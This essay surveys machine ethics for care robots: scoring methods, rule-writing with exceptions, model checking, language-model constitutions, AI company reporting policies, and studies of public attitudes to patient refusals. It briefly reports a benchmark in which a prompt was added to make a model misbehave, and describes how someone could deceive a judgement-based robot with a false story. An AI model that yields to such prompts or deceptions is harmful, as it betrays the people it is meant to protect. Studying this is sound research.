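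They disagreed with it most often about whether to accept a patient's refusal as final. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. But if Annie refuses the tablets a robot brings her, the robot will either offer them again or put them away, so it can't avoid acting on the question.

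### Whether telling the doctor violates autonomy

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to training a machine on ethicists' intuitions and to scoring autonomy. They cite evidence that morally irrelevant features of a situation can sway people's intuitions and that professional ethicists may do no better than anyone else.

Their objection to scoring uses the example of a company that testifies falsely against a manager, sending her to prison, to calm the press and raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the program can forbid this only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 or lower. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough, even though the company does her the same wrong in both cases.

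This is a good argument against adding up scores, but a weaker one against the principle in MedEthEx, under which neither harm nor benefit ever outweighs a fully autonomous refusal. It applies again if a designer uses one total to cover both Annie and everybody she might affect.

Hooker and Kim would instead ask whether the machine's action interferes with a person's plan. A plan has a condition attached, as in "If no cars are coming, I will cross the street." Someone who pulls the walker back when the road is clear violates her autonomy, but not if they pull her away from a car she hasn't noticed, because her plan never included crossing in front of it. Like Mill's argument about the unsafe bridge, this test does not cover a walker who sees the danger and goes ahead anyway.

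They apply the test to a case from the Andersons' work. A patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system has to decide whether to tell its overseer. Hooker and Kim reconstruct the scores as follows:

| Option | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons' answer is that the system should stay silent. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying violates the patient's autonomy at all. She may not want the overseer to know, but that is a preference about what someone else does, and notifying stops her from doing nothing that she had planned. The answer changes if the hospital takes away privileges from patients who miss their medicine, since she may have planned to use them. The system then needs her informed consent in advance, which gives this rule:

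consented to notification ∧ did not take the medicine ⇒ notify the supervisor

Hooker and Kim add that staff should discuss the rule with Annie rather than just give her paperwork, and that she must have realistic alternatives to agreeing. The rule is attractive because she knows what to expect before she refuses anything. It is also more practical than asking her for permission to report her when she wants to keep a secret.

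The reason given for considering notification harmless in the simpler case is too narrow. If the robot tells Annie's employer about her illness, it may not disturb any of her plans, but it still reveals something that was hers to reveal. Telling a doctor who treats her is easier to justify, because she has already let the doctor know about her health. A designer should also decide what happens if Annie agrees on Monday and says "Don't tell anyone" on Tuesday. The rule checks only whether she has consented, so the robot would still report her unless the designer added a way for her to withdraw consent.

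### Default rules and their exceptions

A group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York developed a method that produces rules people can read and argue about. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the method on a robot, still under development, that helps people dress at home. The robot can move clothing, recognise speech, open and close the curtains, and call a remote support team. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

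The method has five stages:

1. List the principles that apply, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. Connect them to what the robot can do, and write simple default rules.
3. Look for concerns that each rule raises.
4. Identify conflicts between principles, decide which matters more in this setting, and write an exception.
5. Check whether the new rule raises new concerns, and if so, go back to the third stage.

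Users, carers, lawyers and others take part throughout. Townsend and colleagues begin with a rule that respects the user's autonomy by making the robot open the curtains when she asks. Somebody then notices that she may be undressed, so they add a defeater to protect her privacy. But a user who can't get her own curtains opened may become very upset, so they add another. The finished rule runs:

- When the user asks for the curtains to be open, the robot opens them,
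- UNLESS she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why,
- UNLESS she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

A later exception overrides an earlier one. The curtains stay closed if the user is undressed, but they open if she is also highly distressed. More exceptions could follow, such as one for a dark room at night that nobody can see into.

This rule concerns an order, but the method also works for refusals. Townsend and colleagues treat withheld agreement as a good reason not to dress someone, and name refused medicine as a conflict between autonomy and preventing harm. A rule in their style for the robot in the corridor might be:

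- When a person tells the robot to let go, it lets go,
- UNLESS he is attacking someone, in which case it holds on and calls for help,
- UNLESS he cannot breathe, in which case it loosens its arms and stays between him and his victim.

Exceptions to a refusal don't all work in the same way. Townsend and colleagues distinguish a defeater that supplies a contrary reason from one that breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion. The woman's danger is a contrary reason, but the man's refusal still counts for something, so the robot should use as little force as it can. If Annie refuses while delirious, her confusion breaks the link between her words and her will. The robot then has to find out what she would want, and her confusion is not a reason to use force. If a programmer wrote both exceptions as UNLESS, this difference would be lost, and the robot might hold Annie down because she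 was confused.

The exception for distress would be dangerous if a designer copied it into a rule about refusals. The robot would again give a calm refusal less weight than an upset one, and the man in the corridor could get free by screaming. The robot would also have to detect distress from a voice or face, and it could miss the distress of people who go quiet when they are frightened.

### Finding rules that conflict

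Suppose a hospital gives Annie's robot two sensible rules. It must call a nurse if a patient who refuses her medicine seems confused, and it must not call anyone if a patient tells it not to. The rules conflict when a confused Annie refuses her medicine and says, "Don't call the nurse." A careful reader would notice the problem with only two rules, but a set of 50 has 1,225 pairs to compare.

Townsend and colleagues left formal checking to separate work. In 2023, Getir Yaman and colleagues, some of them from the same group, published *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, which gives such rules a precise language and translates them into a form that a model checker can read. A model checker is a program that explores the possible sequences of events and looks for one in which something goes wrong. Theirs looks for redundant rules and for pairs of rules that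 require incompatible things, so it would find the conflict about the nurse before any patient encountered it.

The checker can't determine which rule should take priority, so people still have to decide whether a confused patient may stop the robot from calling a nurse. They should probably allow the call, because a nurse at the bedside can find out more without forcing anything on the patient.

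It also can't find an exception that nobody has thought of. If the designers never imagined a patient with aphasia, a consistent set of rules may still treat her silence as agreement. Townsend and colleagues accept that they can't be sure of finding every defeater. In their approach, designers stop refining a rule when further refinement no longer increases their confidence in it, and reopen it when something new comes up.

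### Rules written by a language model

A language model can write rules much faster than a committee. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn them into more than 13,000 rules. They then built "constitutions" from random selections of these rules, adding one rule at a time. The model rejected any new rule that had ethical problems or overlapped with a more important rule already on the list. For one constitution of 128 rules, it rejected 579 for ethical problems and 1,446 for overlapping.

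Following a constitution raised a model's agreement with human judgements from 79.4% to 95.8%. When the researchers added a prompt meant to make the model misbehave, the constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%. However, the human-labelled test has only 51 questions, and its labels come from answers on which people agreed, so it would tend to leave out disputed refusals.

One raw rule, drawn from the play *R.U.R.*, was "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Under this rule, a robot that counted holding someone as violence could do so to defend itself but not to defend the woman in the corridor. Sermanet and colleagues have the model look for problems like this and amend the rules. They do not intend the results for robots that need safety guarantees, and they acknowledge that comparing rules two at a time can miss conflicts among several.

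### What AI companies ask of their models

The companies behind the best-known language models also publish long documents about how the models should behave. Because a chatbot cannot physically restrain anyone, the question is usually whether to give help that the user wants. The closest it can come to overriding a refusal is telling someone else about the user against the user's wishes.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, Anthropic prefers good judgement to fixed rules, partly because a rule can backfire in cases its writers did not foresee. One example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

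If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. When a request could do harm, Claude should consider, among other things, how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether it would fall only on people who have consented to the risk. The last factor resembles the distinction between risk to self and risk to others, but consent alone does not decide the answer.

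Some protections don't depend on that weighing. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic thinks such reporting could be right in principle, but that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes would do serious harm. This caution has a drawback in the corridor example. A robot that could never contact outsiders without its owner's permission would be no help to a woman whom the owner was beating.

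OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In its 2025 editions, OpenAI asks its models to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, for example by warning a user who is about to mix bleach and ammonia. If someone is in danger, the model should urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line, but it should not intervene in other ways. The user can ignore this advice, as Annie can ignore a reminder.

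### Raising the alarm without consent

OpenAI can take steps that its model is not allowed to take. In August 2025, the company said it sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy.

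OpenAI treats minors differently from adults. In September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. In December, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for teenagers that put their safety ahead of other goals.

| Person at serious risk | User is an adult | User is under 18 |
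|---|---|---|
| Someone else | Police, if the threat is imminent | Police, if the threat is imminent |
| The user | Crisis resources, but no police referral | Parents, then the authorities if harm is imminent |

This is roughly Mill's position, including his exception for children. But age is only a crude substitute for judging a person's capacity, since an adult in a suicidal crisis may lack it and a 17-year-old may have it. Users can at least know an age rule beforehand, though a company that guesses ages from conversations will sometimes contact an adult's parents or treat a child as an adult.

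The policy on adults looks less protective than a nurse, who would probably tell someone about a patient's plan to kill himself. One reason is scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Sending police to all of them would expose many frightened people to armed strangers, and others would learn not to confide in the chatbot. A care robot has its patient's location and can fetch a nurse who knows her, so its designer has less reason to choose between silence and the police.

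### "Don't tell my doctor"

Suppose Annie refuses her tablets and then says, "Don't tell my doctor." A robot using the Andersons' scores would keep quiet while she risked only a little discomfort, but would notify the doctor despite her request once the expected harm was serious enough. Its behaviour would depend on how ethicists had scored a few other cases. Its typical error would be to extend their answers to a case that differed in a way they hadn't scored; for example, it might treat a secret about an abortion like one about a missed vitamin.

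A robot with default rules would keep Annie's secret unless a listed exception applied. She could read the list before letting the robot into her room, and if the robot broke a rule, her lawyer could point to the line. Its errors would come from missing exceptions and from sensors that wrongly triggered the listed ones. If "seems confused" was on the list, the robot would call the doctor every time it mistook her accent for slurred speech.

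A robot that relied on a language model's judgement could notice things no one had listed, such as Annie's fear of this particular doctor and her willingness to talk to another. But she could not know in advance what it would decide, and it might decide differently the next day. People can also argue with it. The man in the corridor would tell it that the woman was having a seizure and that he was holding her down for her own safety. A robot with a fixed rule might be just as easy to deceive, but engineers could find out which false statement made it open its arms and change that line of the rule.

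How much harm each kind of error does depends on what the robot is about to do. Annie can correct the robot if it misjudges a conversation, so a designer can rely on judgement there. But she may not be able to stop it if it misjudges whether to hold her down. Rules that forbid force except in a few listed circumstances are safer for that decision, even though the list will sometimes omit a circumstance it should have included. Telling the doctor falls between these two, because nobody touches Annie but the doctor can't forget what the robot has said. When the robot arrives, it should therefore tell Annie what it will report and to whom.

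## What people accept from a robot when a patient refuses

Anderson and Anderson trained their programs on ethicists' judgements. Another way to find rules for Annie's robot is to ask the people who might live with it. Researchers have done this with surveys, short invented stories and group discussions, mostly about patients who refuse their doctors' advice.

### The survey about Annie

Annie first appeared in an online survey of Americans published in 2020. Its two researchers took the role of robot developers looking for rules that nearly everyone would accept. They kept 223 of the 304 people who completed the survey. Most of those excluded had failed an attention check or seemed to be outside the United States. The median age was 34, and few respondents worked in health care.

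The researchers listed twelve things the robot could do after Annie refused. Six affected her privacy, such as telling her doctor. The other six affected her autonomy, such as asking her again, cutting off her entertainment or physically restraining her.

Respondents first ranked the actions in each set by how seriously they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. With this many people, *W* is almost equal to the average correlation between two respondents' rankings. It was 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy, so people agreed much more about which actions were worse violations of Annie's autonomy than about which were worse violations of her privacy.

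Respondents then read eight versions of Annie's story, which differed only in the illness she would develop, and ticked every action they thought permissible. The illnesses ranged in severity from 0.003 to 0.778 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. Respondents allowed the robot to do more when the illness was more severe. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer.

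The researchers drew five rules from the results:

1. Always ask the patient again.
2. Never restrain her.
3. If she faces acute schizophrenia, always do something.
4. If the illness is severe, record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts.
5. If the illness is less severe, never restrict her autonomy.

The rules about asking again and telling the doctor don't follow from the answers, because respondents said what the robot may do, not what it must do. Someone who thinks the robot may ask Annie again can also think it may accept her first answer. The two prohibitions have better support, because people who consider an action impermissible think the robot must not take it. The rule about schizophrenia also has better support, because people who rule out doing nothing think the robot must do something.

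Respondents disagreed about restricting Annie's autonomy when she faced one of the three worst illnesses (acute schizophrenia, severe depression and severe Parkinson's disease). Some may have thought that a bad enough illness outweighs her refusal. But two of the three are mental illnesses, so some respondents may have doubted her capacity or feared that she would hurt somebody. Annie refused before the episode began, so the illness is not evidence that she lacked capacity then. The story was too short to make that clear, and the researchers suspect that people's differing assumptions caused some of the disagreement.

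### A doctor's order to use force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, focuses on the use of force, whereas the survey included restraint only as one action on a list. Participants read a story set in 2035 in a Finnish hospital, where a patient in compulsory treatment refuses medicine. The chief physician tells a nurse called Lena that the patient must take it, though Lena knows it is not absolutely necessary. In some versions she forces it on the patient, and in others she defies the order. Half the participants read about a human nurse and half about a robot.

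Participants then rated ten statements about Lena's conduct, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane, which gave a score from 1 to 7. In all four main experiments, people on average preferred the nurse who left the patient alone. They also gave a robot that used force a lower score than a human who did the same:

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
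|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether Lena was good at her job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| 500 people online | Whether the chief physician was a human or an AI | About 0.7 |

The paper reports 1.44 for the last experiment. The table shows half of that, because the test statistics suggest that 1.44 is the sum of the gaps under the two kinds of physician. The abstract gives a total of 2,150 participants, but these four samples add up to 1,883.

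People consistently disapproved more of robots than of humans for using force, but the difference was modest. It explained 2% to 6% of the variation in scores, leaving aside the other factors. When Lena respected the refusal, people usually rated the human and the robot about equally.

Laakasuo and colleagues varied the other details to rule out simpler explanations. People still rated the robot's use of force lower when the story praised the robot's work, so they didn't dislike it only because they assumed robots were incompetent. The gap also didn't depend on whether the patient died or whether a human gave the order. The most popular combination in the last experiment was a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI physician.

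These variations also show a problem with copying people's judgements into a robot. When the story described the human nurse as incompetent, participants preferred, by 0.35 points, that she force the medicine on the patient. They may have thought that a bad nurse should follow orders. But the patient had refused just as clearly, and a patient's right to refuse should not depend on how well the nurse does her job.

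In another experiment, with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions, the researchers varied whether colleagues liked the nurse. Participants showed no significant overall preference for leaving the patient alone, but they again wanted the unpopular human nurse to use force.

A death the next day also lowered approval of Lena's decision, whichever she had made, although the story did not say she had caused it. A robot cannot use this judgement or a patient's later gratitude to decide what to do, because both come after the decision.

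The story makes the preference for respecting the refusal hard to interpret. The medicine is not essential, so people had little reason to want force, and they might have answered differently if the patient would have died without it. Lena also has to disobey a doctor to respect the refusal, so some participants may have admired her for resisting a needlessly harsh order, whatever they thought about refusals in general. And a patient in compulsory treatment may have no legal right to refuse, which could have made other participants more tolerant of force than they would be in Annie's case.

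### Why a robot's force seems worse

Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, after reading them the version in which a robot forces the medicine on the patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved.

The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been worse than the robot. Some thought so, because she would have known what she was doing. Others preferred a human because the patient could ask her for reasons, and she could ask the doctor what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman said she would be uneasy because she could not know whether a doctor had ordered the medicine.

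A designer could address her worry by having the robot show the patient the order, explain the reasons for it and put the doctor on the screen. This might make people less afraid of the robot, but it would not make force acceptable if the patient still refused.

Two-thirds of the residents blamed the doctor or the programmer for the robot's use of force, and were adamant that the robot was not responsible. The residents who needed the most care objected less strongly, and supposed they would get used to anything. This is a reason to be careful with approval from people who already depend on others, since some may not object to a robot acting without their consent because they no longer expect to be asked.

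### Insisting without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the Finnish story and removed the use of force. In their version, Lena is a nurse or a robot who looks after Mrs M. at home. Mrs M. has a physical illness and no cognitive problems, and she refuses her medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the decision or says that she does not accept it and that Mrs M. will have to take the medicine. The story ends before anyone does anything to Mrs M.

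The researchers analysed answers from 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal. They rated Lena from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Lena's decision explained about a quarter of the variation in how warm she seemed, but less than 2% for competence and trustworthiness. Insisting made her seem more trustworthy only when she had talked about the medicine's benefits.

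People can therefore think a nurse is good at her job and still think she did the wrong thing. When testing its robot, a company that asked customers only whether they trusted it might build one that insists, while a company that asked only whether the robot seemed warm might build one that gives up without mentioning that the illness is serious.

Even when Lena insisted, she scored 4.54 for moral acceptance, above the midpoint of the scale. Participants preferred her to respect the refusal, but on average they did not condemn her for telling a patient what she had to do. They might have been less tolerant if Lena had then held Mrs M.'s jaw open.

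Unlike the Finnish experiments, this one found no significant difference between people's moral acceptance of humans and of robots, whichever decision the human or robot made. The sample was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference as big as most of those in Finland. One plausible explanation is that people object to a robot's force more than to its opinions. Another is that this robot gave Mrs M. a reason, which some of the Finnish residents had wanted. Soares and colleagues changed both of these details, the patient's circumstances and the country all at once, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered.

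Participants held the human nurse much more responsible than the robot, by 4.44 to 3.30, whether or not she respected the refusal. If people don't hold a robot responsible for what it does to Annie, its owner should tell her in advance which person is responsible.

### What older people and their carers want

In these experiments, the story ends when Lena makes her decision, but a real patient and her carers can bargain for weeks. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, report on discussions in which people could suggest ways to resolve a disagreement. A European project developing a home robot held these discussions with 123 people in 21 groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. Nine groups were made up of older people, 55 in all. The others were made up of either professional carers or family and friends who looked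 after someone.

The groups discussed four invented people who did not want what their robots were meant to do or what their families wanted for them. Marie has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved around, but she ignores the robot when it suggests a walk. Frank's daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make friends. Nina's robot will not help her until she says "please". Louis falls about once a week and does not want the robot to alert his family.

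The older participants usually thought that the person's wishes should prevail, but they looked for a compromise first. If Marie wanted to watch television, the robot could suggest the walk later. They approved of persuasion, and some also approved of trickery. One suggested that the daughter pretend to press a wrong button so that Frank would discover the forum by accident. This would get round Frank's earlier refusal, though nobody would force him to do anything.

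Participants were more willing to override Louis. They sympathised with his wish to get up by himself but were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help, even if he was stuck on the floor. In the story, he had recently lain there for several hours and developed an infection. Draper and colleagues report that participants generally assumed a robot should respond when a person is at serious risk, but did not agree on how serious the risk had to be.

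The American survey had a similar result, although its methods were very different. In both studies, many people would let a robot tell someone else about a serious danger even if the person at risk objected, but they were much less willing to let it control what that person did. Survey respondents rejected restraint even for the worst illnesses.

The discussions are evidence against the survey's rule that the robot should always ask again. One British participant disliked the idea of a robot nagging Marie because it knew she hadn't moved. A robot programmed to follow the rule literally would never stop asking, but most survey respondents probably meant that it should ask once more after an explanation.

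Opinions about Nina varied by country. The Dutch groups valued politeness more, even towards a machine, and were more willing to let the robot encourage politeness. Some participants in other countries found this infantilising. Several also worried that Nina could be harmed if the robot refused to help her.

Some participants thought that anyone who accepts a robot for her health has agreed to cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues partly agree. They think Marie must be free to withdraw her consent, so nobody may compel her to walk. But they also think the provider may take the robot away if she won't cooperate, as long as its goals were reasonable and she understood them in advance.

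That seems fair if Marie would lose only a convenience. But one family carer imagined people signing an agreement to have the robot instead of moving into a care home. If losing the robot meant losing her home, Marie might follow its every suggestion, and her cooperation would be poor evidence that she agreed.

The professional carers were less willing to give way than the other groups. One would have told Louis that they could not go on supporting him at home unless he accepted the alerts. Their concern was real, because their time was limited and other clients needed it. But their answers also show that it matters whom a developer asks, because people who have to deal with the consequences of a fall may want a robot to report it when the person who fell does not.

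Draper and colleagues also warn against treating an older person's "no" as a disguised request for company. A carer might respond to Marie's refusal by cheerfully offering to take the walk with her, as a parent might suggest to a child that they brush their teeth together. Draper and colleagues think a clear refusal from an older adult should normally mean the same as one from a younger adult.

### Letting the public choose the rules

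The researchers who invented Annie think developers should use surveys to choose a robot's rules. They argue that social rules emerge in much the same way, as members of a group trade off their needs and values. A survey also produces rules that anyone can read and dispute, which is harder to do with a program trained on examples.

But approval does not make an act right. Even if 90% of respondents had allowed the robot to restrain Annie, restraining her would still have wronged her, because the decision about her tablets was not theirs to make. A survey also cannot be the reason her refusal counts. A robot that left her alone only because 223 strangers disapproved of restraint would have to restrain her if the next 223 approved.

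Supporters of rules based on public acceptance can reply that acceptance gives a rule legitimacy, even if it doesn't show that the rule is morally right. People will go on disagreeing about ethics, and the robot needs some rule in the meantime. On this view, a rule the public accepts is more legitimate than one engineers chose in private. This is a good reply for questions that a person's authority over her own life doesn't settle, such as how much risk to other people counts as ordinary. It is much weaker for questions about what others may do to her body, because a right to refuse exists partly to protect people from majorities.

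Even when the public should decide, a survey is a poor way for it to do so. People usually regard a public decision as legitimate because those affected could take part, hear each other's arguments and try to change the result later. Annie's survey offered none of this, and few of its respondents worked in health care. In the study by Soares and colleagues, only 11.5% of participants had ever needed care at home themselves. The European discussions came closer because participants could answer one another and many knew the situations from experience, but 123 people in three countries cannot represent everyone who might get a robot.

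Asking people about each action separately can also leave a robot with no option that most people accept. Suppose Annie has refused twice and the robot can drop the matter, tell her doctor or tell her sister. If a different third of the public accepts each option and accepts only that one, two-thirds reject whatever the robot does. A developer can avoid this by asking people to choose between whole policies instead of approving actions one by one, though there may still be no policy that most people like.

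People's opinions may also change when they meet a real robot. Annie's inventors mention a survey in 27 European countries in which more than half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care, whereas studies of robots already in use have generally found positive attitudes. They expect people to agree more about a particular machine in a particular place. That is a reason to ask people again after a trial, including those who dropped out, since those who kept the robot are likely to have had better experiences with it.

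These studies concern people who mainly endanger themselves, which is their largest gap as a guide for protective robots. Louis's falls made work for his daughters-in-law, but he did not attack them. If a developer took "never restrain" from Annie's survey and built it into a general-purpose robot, the robot would release the man in the corridor, although nobody had asked the respondents about him.

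Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others that offers some evidence about cases where other people are in danger. In it, a runaway trolley will hit four people unless someone sacrifices another person. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. This suggests that people might not forgive a robot for standing still while a man beats a woman. But unlike the man in the corridor, the person sacrificed to stop the trolley is innocent. Researchers could test the corridor case directly by describing a robot holding the man and changing only whether it does so to protect him or the woman.

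## What context can settle

A jogger whom a robot has grabbed by mistake might say "Let go", and so might a man it is keeping away from the woman he was beating. The robot should release only the jogger. The right response depends on context, but a programmer can't implement that until somebody specifies which facts matter and how each one should change what the robot does. These rules have to be set before anyone refuses, or the robot's owner could pick whichever fact suited the result they wanted.

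"It depends on context" should therefore mean that a robot may respond differently to two refusals only if they differ in a fact the designer listed in advance.

### Facts that can change the response

Seven facts matter most:

- Who would suffer the harm. Protecting someone else can justify force against an attacker, but a capable adult's refusal rules out force for her own good.
- How severe the harm would be. A mild rash is no reason to wake a doctor at three in the morning.
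- How soon it would happen.
- Whether anyone could undo it. Annie can often take a missed tablet later, but nobody can reverse a death.
- How intrusive the robot's response would be.
- What the robot's role is. A robot that nurses have introduced to Annie as part of her care has more business asking about her tablets than one that came to mop the floor.
- Whether a person can take over in time.

The list leaves out capacity because capacity determines whether a refusal is valid. It also leaves out how loudly someone refuses and who paid for the robot.

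Some of these facts mean little by themselves. An illness that could kill Annie within an hour leaves plenty of time if a nurse is next door, but not if the nearest person is two hours away. Greater danger can justify more force when other people are at risk, but if the danger is to Annie alone, it justifies only more effort to persuade her and to bring someone who can help.

Paluch, Aal and colleagues (2023), in *Heteromated Decision-Making*, describe balancing autonomy and safety in dementia care as "highly contextual". In their workshops with ten experts from Austria, Germany and Japan, one expert said a robot's independence can be a problem when the robot works beside a carer who is meant to control it.

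A robot's role can also be an excuse for doing nothing. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is assigned to clean that floor later. Leaving a spill does little harm. But if a cleaning robot in the corridor left the woman to a security robot that had broken down, nobody would help her. The cleaning robot should leave her protection to someone else only once they have arrived.

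### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy takes a more radical view of context in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, where he argues that a fact that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

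Robots would face such reversals too. Struggling is a reason to let go if Annie is pulling her arm away from a robot that is steadying her, but a reason to hold on if the man in the corridor is struggling towards the woman. A robot that gave struggling the same weight in every case would get one of these wrong.

Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that enable them to count. If you promise to do something, the promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is not a further reason, but if someone had, the promise might not count. Similarly, Annie's refusal is the reason to leave the tablets in the packet, and her capacity enables the refusal to settle the matter. A program that scored capacity as one more point in favour of leaving her alone would misrepresent its role.

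Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), his opponents reply that a reason for an act in one case could count against it in another, but in regular ways that people can write down. For example, the rule "Let go when someone struggles, unless he is attacking somebody" covers both Annie and the man. But people may not be able to write enough of these rules. *Why machines cannot be moral* argues that AI systems face such varied situations that it is hard to see how specifying their ethical decisions beforehand could prevent mistreatment.

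A robot that judged each case afresh would have a different problem, because people could not tell what it was going to do. The philosopher Brad Hooker makes this point about people, who need to predict one another to cooperate. Dancy answers that people can judge case by case and still be predictable, since others can expect them to respond sensibly to the situation. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's book *Ethics without Principles*, replies that it is still easier to predict what follows from a principle, partly because Dancy thinks almost any fact that favours an action in one case might count against it in another.

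Dancy's answer is weaker for robots than for people. A patient can guess what a nurse will do because they notice much the same things. She can't predict a robot this way, because it may miss a sob or react to a shadow. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that people can trust autonomous robots only if they know which principles the robots apply and can predict how the robots will apply them. Paluch and colleagues report that carers prefer robots that behave in a standard way, although this finding is based on discussions among experts. Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically* points out that predictable behaviour also helps people divide up the work. If a nurse knows that the robot will only stand in the doorway, she knows she must calm the patient herself.

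Slavkovik and colleagues describe a "predictably non-compliant" machine, which runs a command through a known series of checks when a threshold is met, such as a sign that the command may be unethical. They contrast it with a machine that learns from experience which commands to question. The predictable design suits refusals better because Annie could read the checks in advance, as she could a list of default rules.

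A rule with forty exceptions is also hard to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of flexible principles have to show that principles and judgement together are more predictable than judgement alone. The list of facts should therefore be short, even though a longer one would fit more cases.

### A ladder from asking to restraining

The robot also needs a list of things it can do, from the least intrusive to the most:

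1. Ask again, in case it misheard or the person has changed their mind.
2. Explain the danger and find out what the person objects to.
3. Report the refusal to someone who can help.
4. Delay the person for a few seconds, for example to make sure they know a bridge is unsafe.
5. Block the way until someone comes.
6. Restrain the person by holding them.

Two principles limit how forcefully a robot may intervene. Under the principle of the least restrictive alternative, the robot should choose the mildest response that would work. Under the principle of proportionality, the response must not be out of scale with the danger. Both are necessary. If a man snatched a woman's sandwich and the robot could get it back only by breaking his arm, doing so would satisfy the first principle but would still be wrong because the harm would be disproportionate.

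The robot does not have to try every step in turn. In the corridor, it has no time to explain anything, and it can ring the police while moving between the man and the woman. It must also scale back its response when the danger passes, which is easy to forget when programming a machine to escalate.

When a capable adult endangers only herself, the robot should go no further up the ladder than a report that she knew it would make. The one exception is a brief delay if she may not know about the danger. The order of the steps is only approximate, since Annie might rather wait thirty seconds at a door than have her doctor learn a secret.

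### How home-care staff judge risk

*Blurred lines* (Hertzberg, Heggestad and Magelssen, 2023) examines how home-care staff in three Norwegian municipalities deal with refusals. Hertzberg accompanied six staff members on their visits and helped with the care, and the researchers interviewed the six and some of their colleagues. Refusals were the most common ethical problem they found.

The staff said they put care first when a patient refused vital help. A carer the researchers call Ida described a patient who grows pale and clammy, breathes fast and does not want her to call the emergency unit. If she thought his life and health were at stake, she said, "I have to call, even if the patient is lucid and oriented." On the ladder this is only a report, though Ida regarded it as overruling him. A lucid patient can still refuse to get in when the ambulance arrives. A robot could make the same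 call without using force.

When the risk was low, as when a patient refused to wash, staff usually waited and acted only if they had to. But the harm from small refusals can accumulate. Hertzberg saw staff accept refusals of catheter care and diabetic foot care, although these refusals could eventually become dangerous. A robot that judged each refusal separately might rate every one as low risk. A robot should instead count refusals, so that it fetches somebody after the tenth refused meal even though it was right to accept the first.

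Much of the work was gentle persuasion over a long time. One carer found that a woman who did not want to shower liked having her hair rolled up, and now rolls it for her after every shower. Ida said it could take two or three months before she could comb someone's hair or change their blouse.

Some staff used threats or lies to persuade patients. A carer called Elise told a patient, "I will not leave until you have eaten", and the patient began to eat. Other staff moved patients into a nursing home after telling them they were going to a café. "We cannot tie him up," one explained. Hertzberg and colleagues place such tactics on a scale that runs from persuasion through manipulation to coercion. Nobody held these patients down, so a robot that measured only physical force might treat a threat as another request. Its designer needs to rule out threats and lies at every step.

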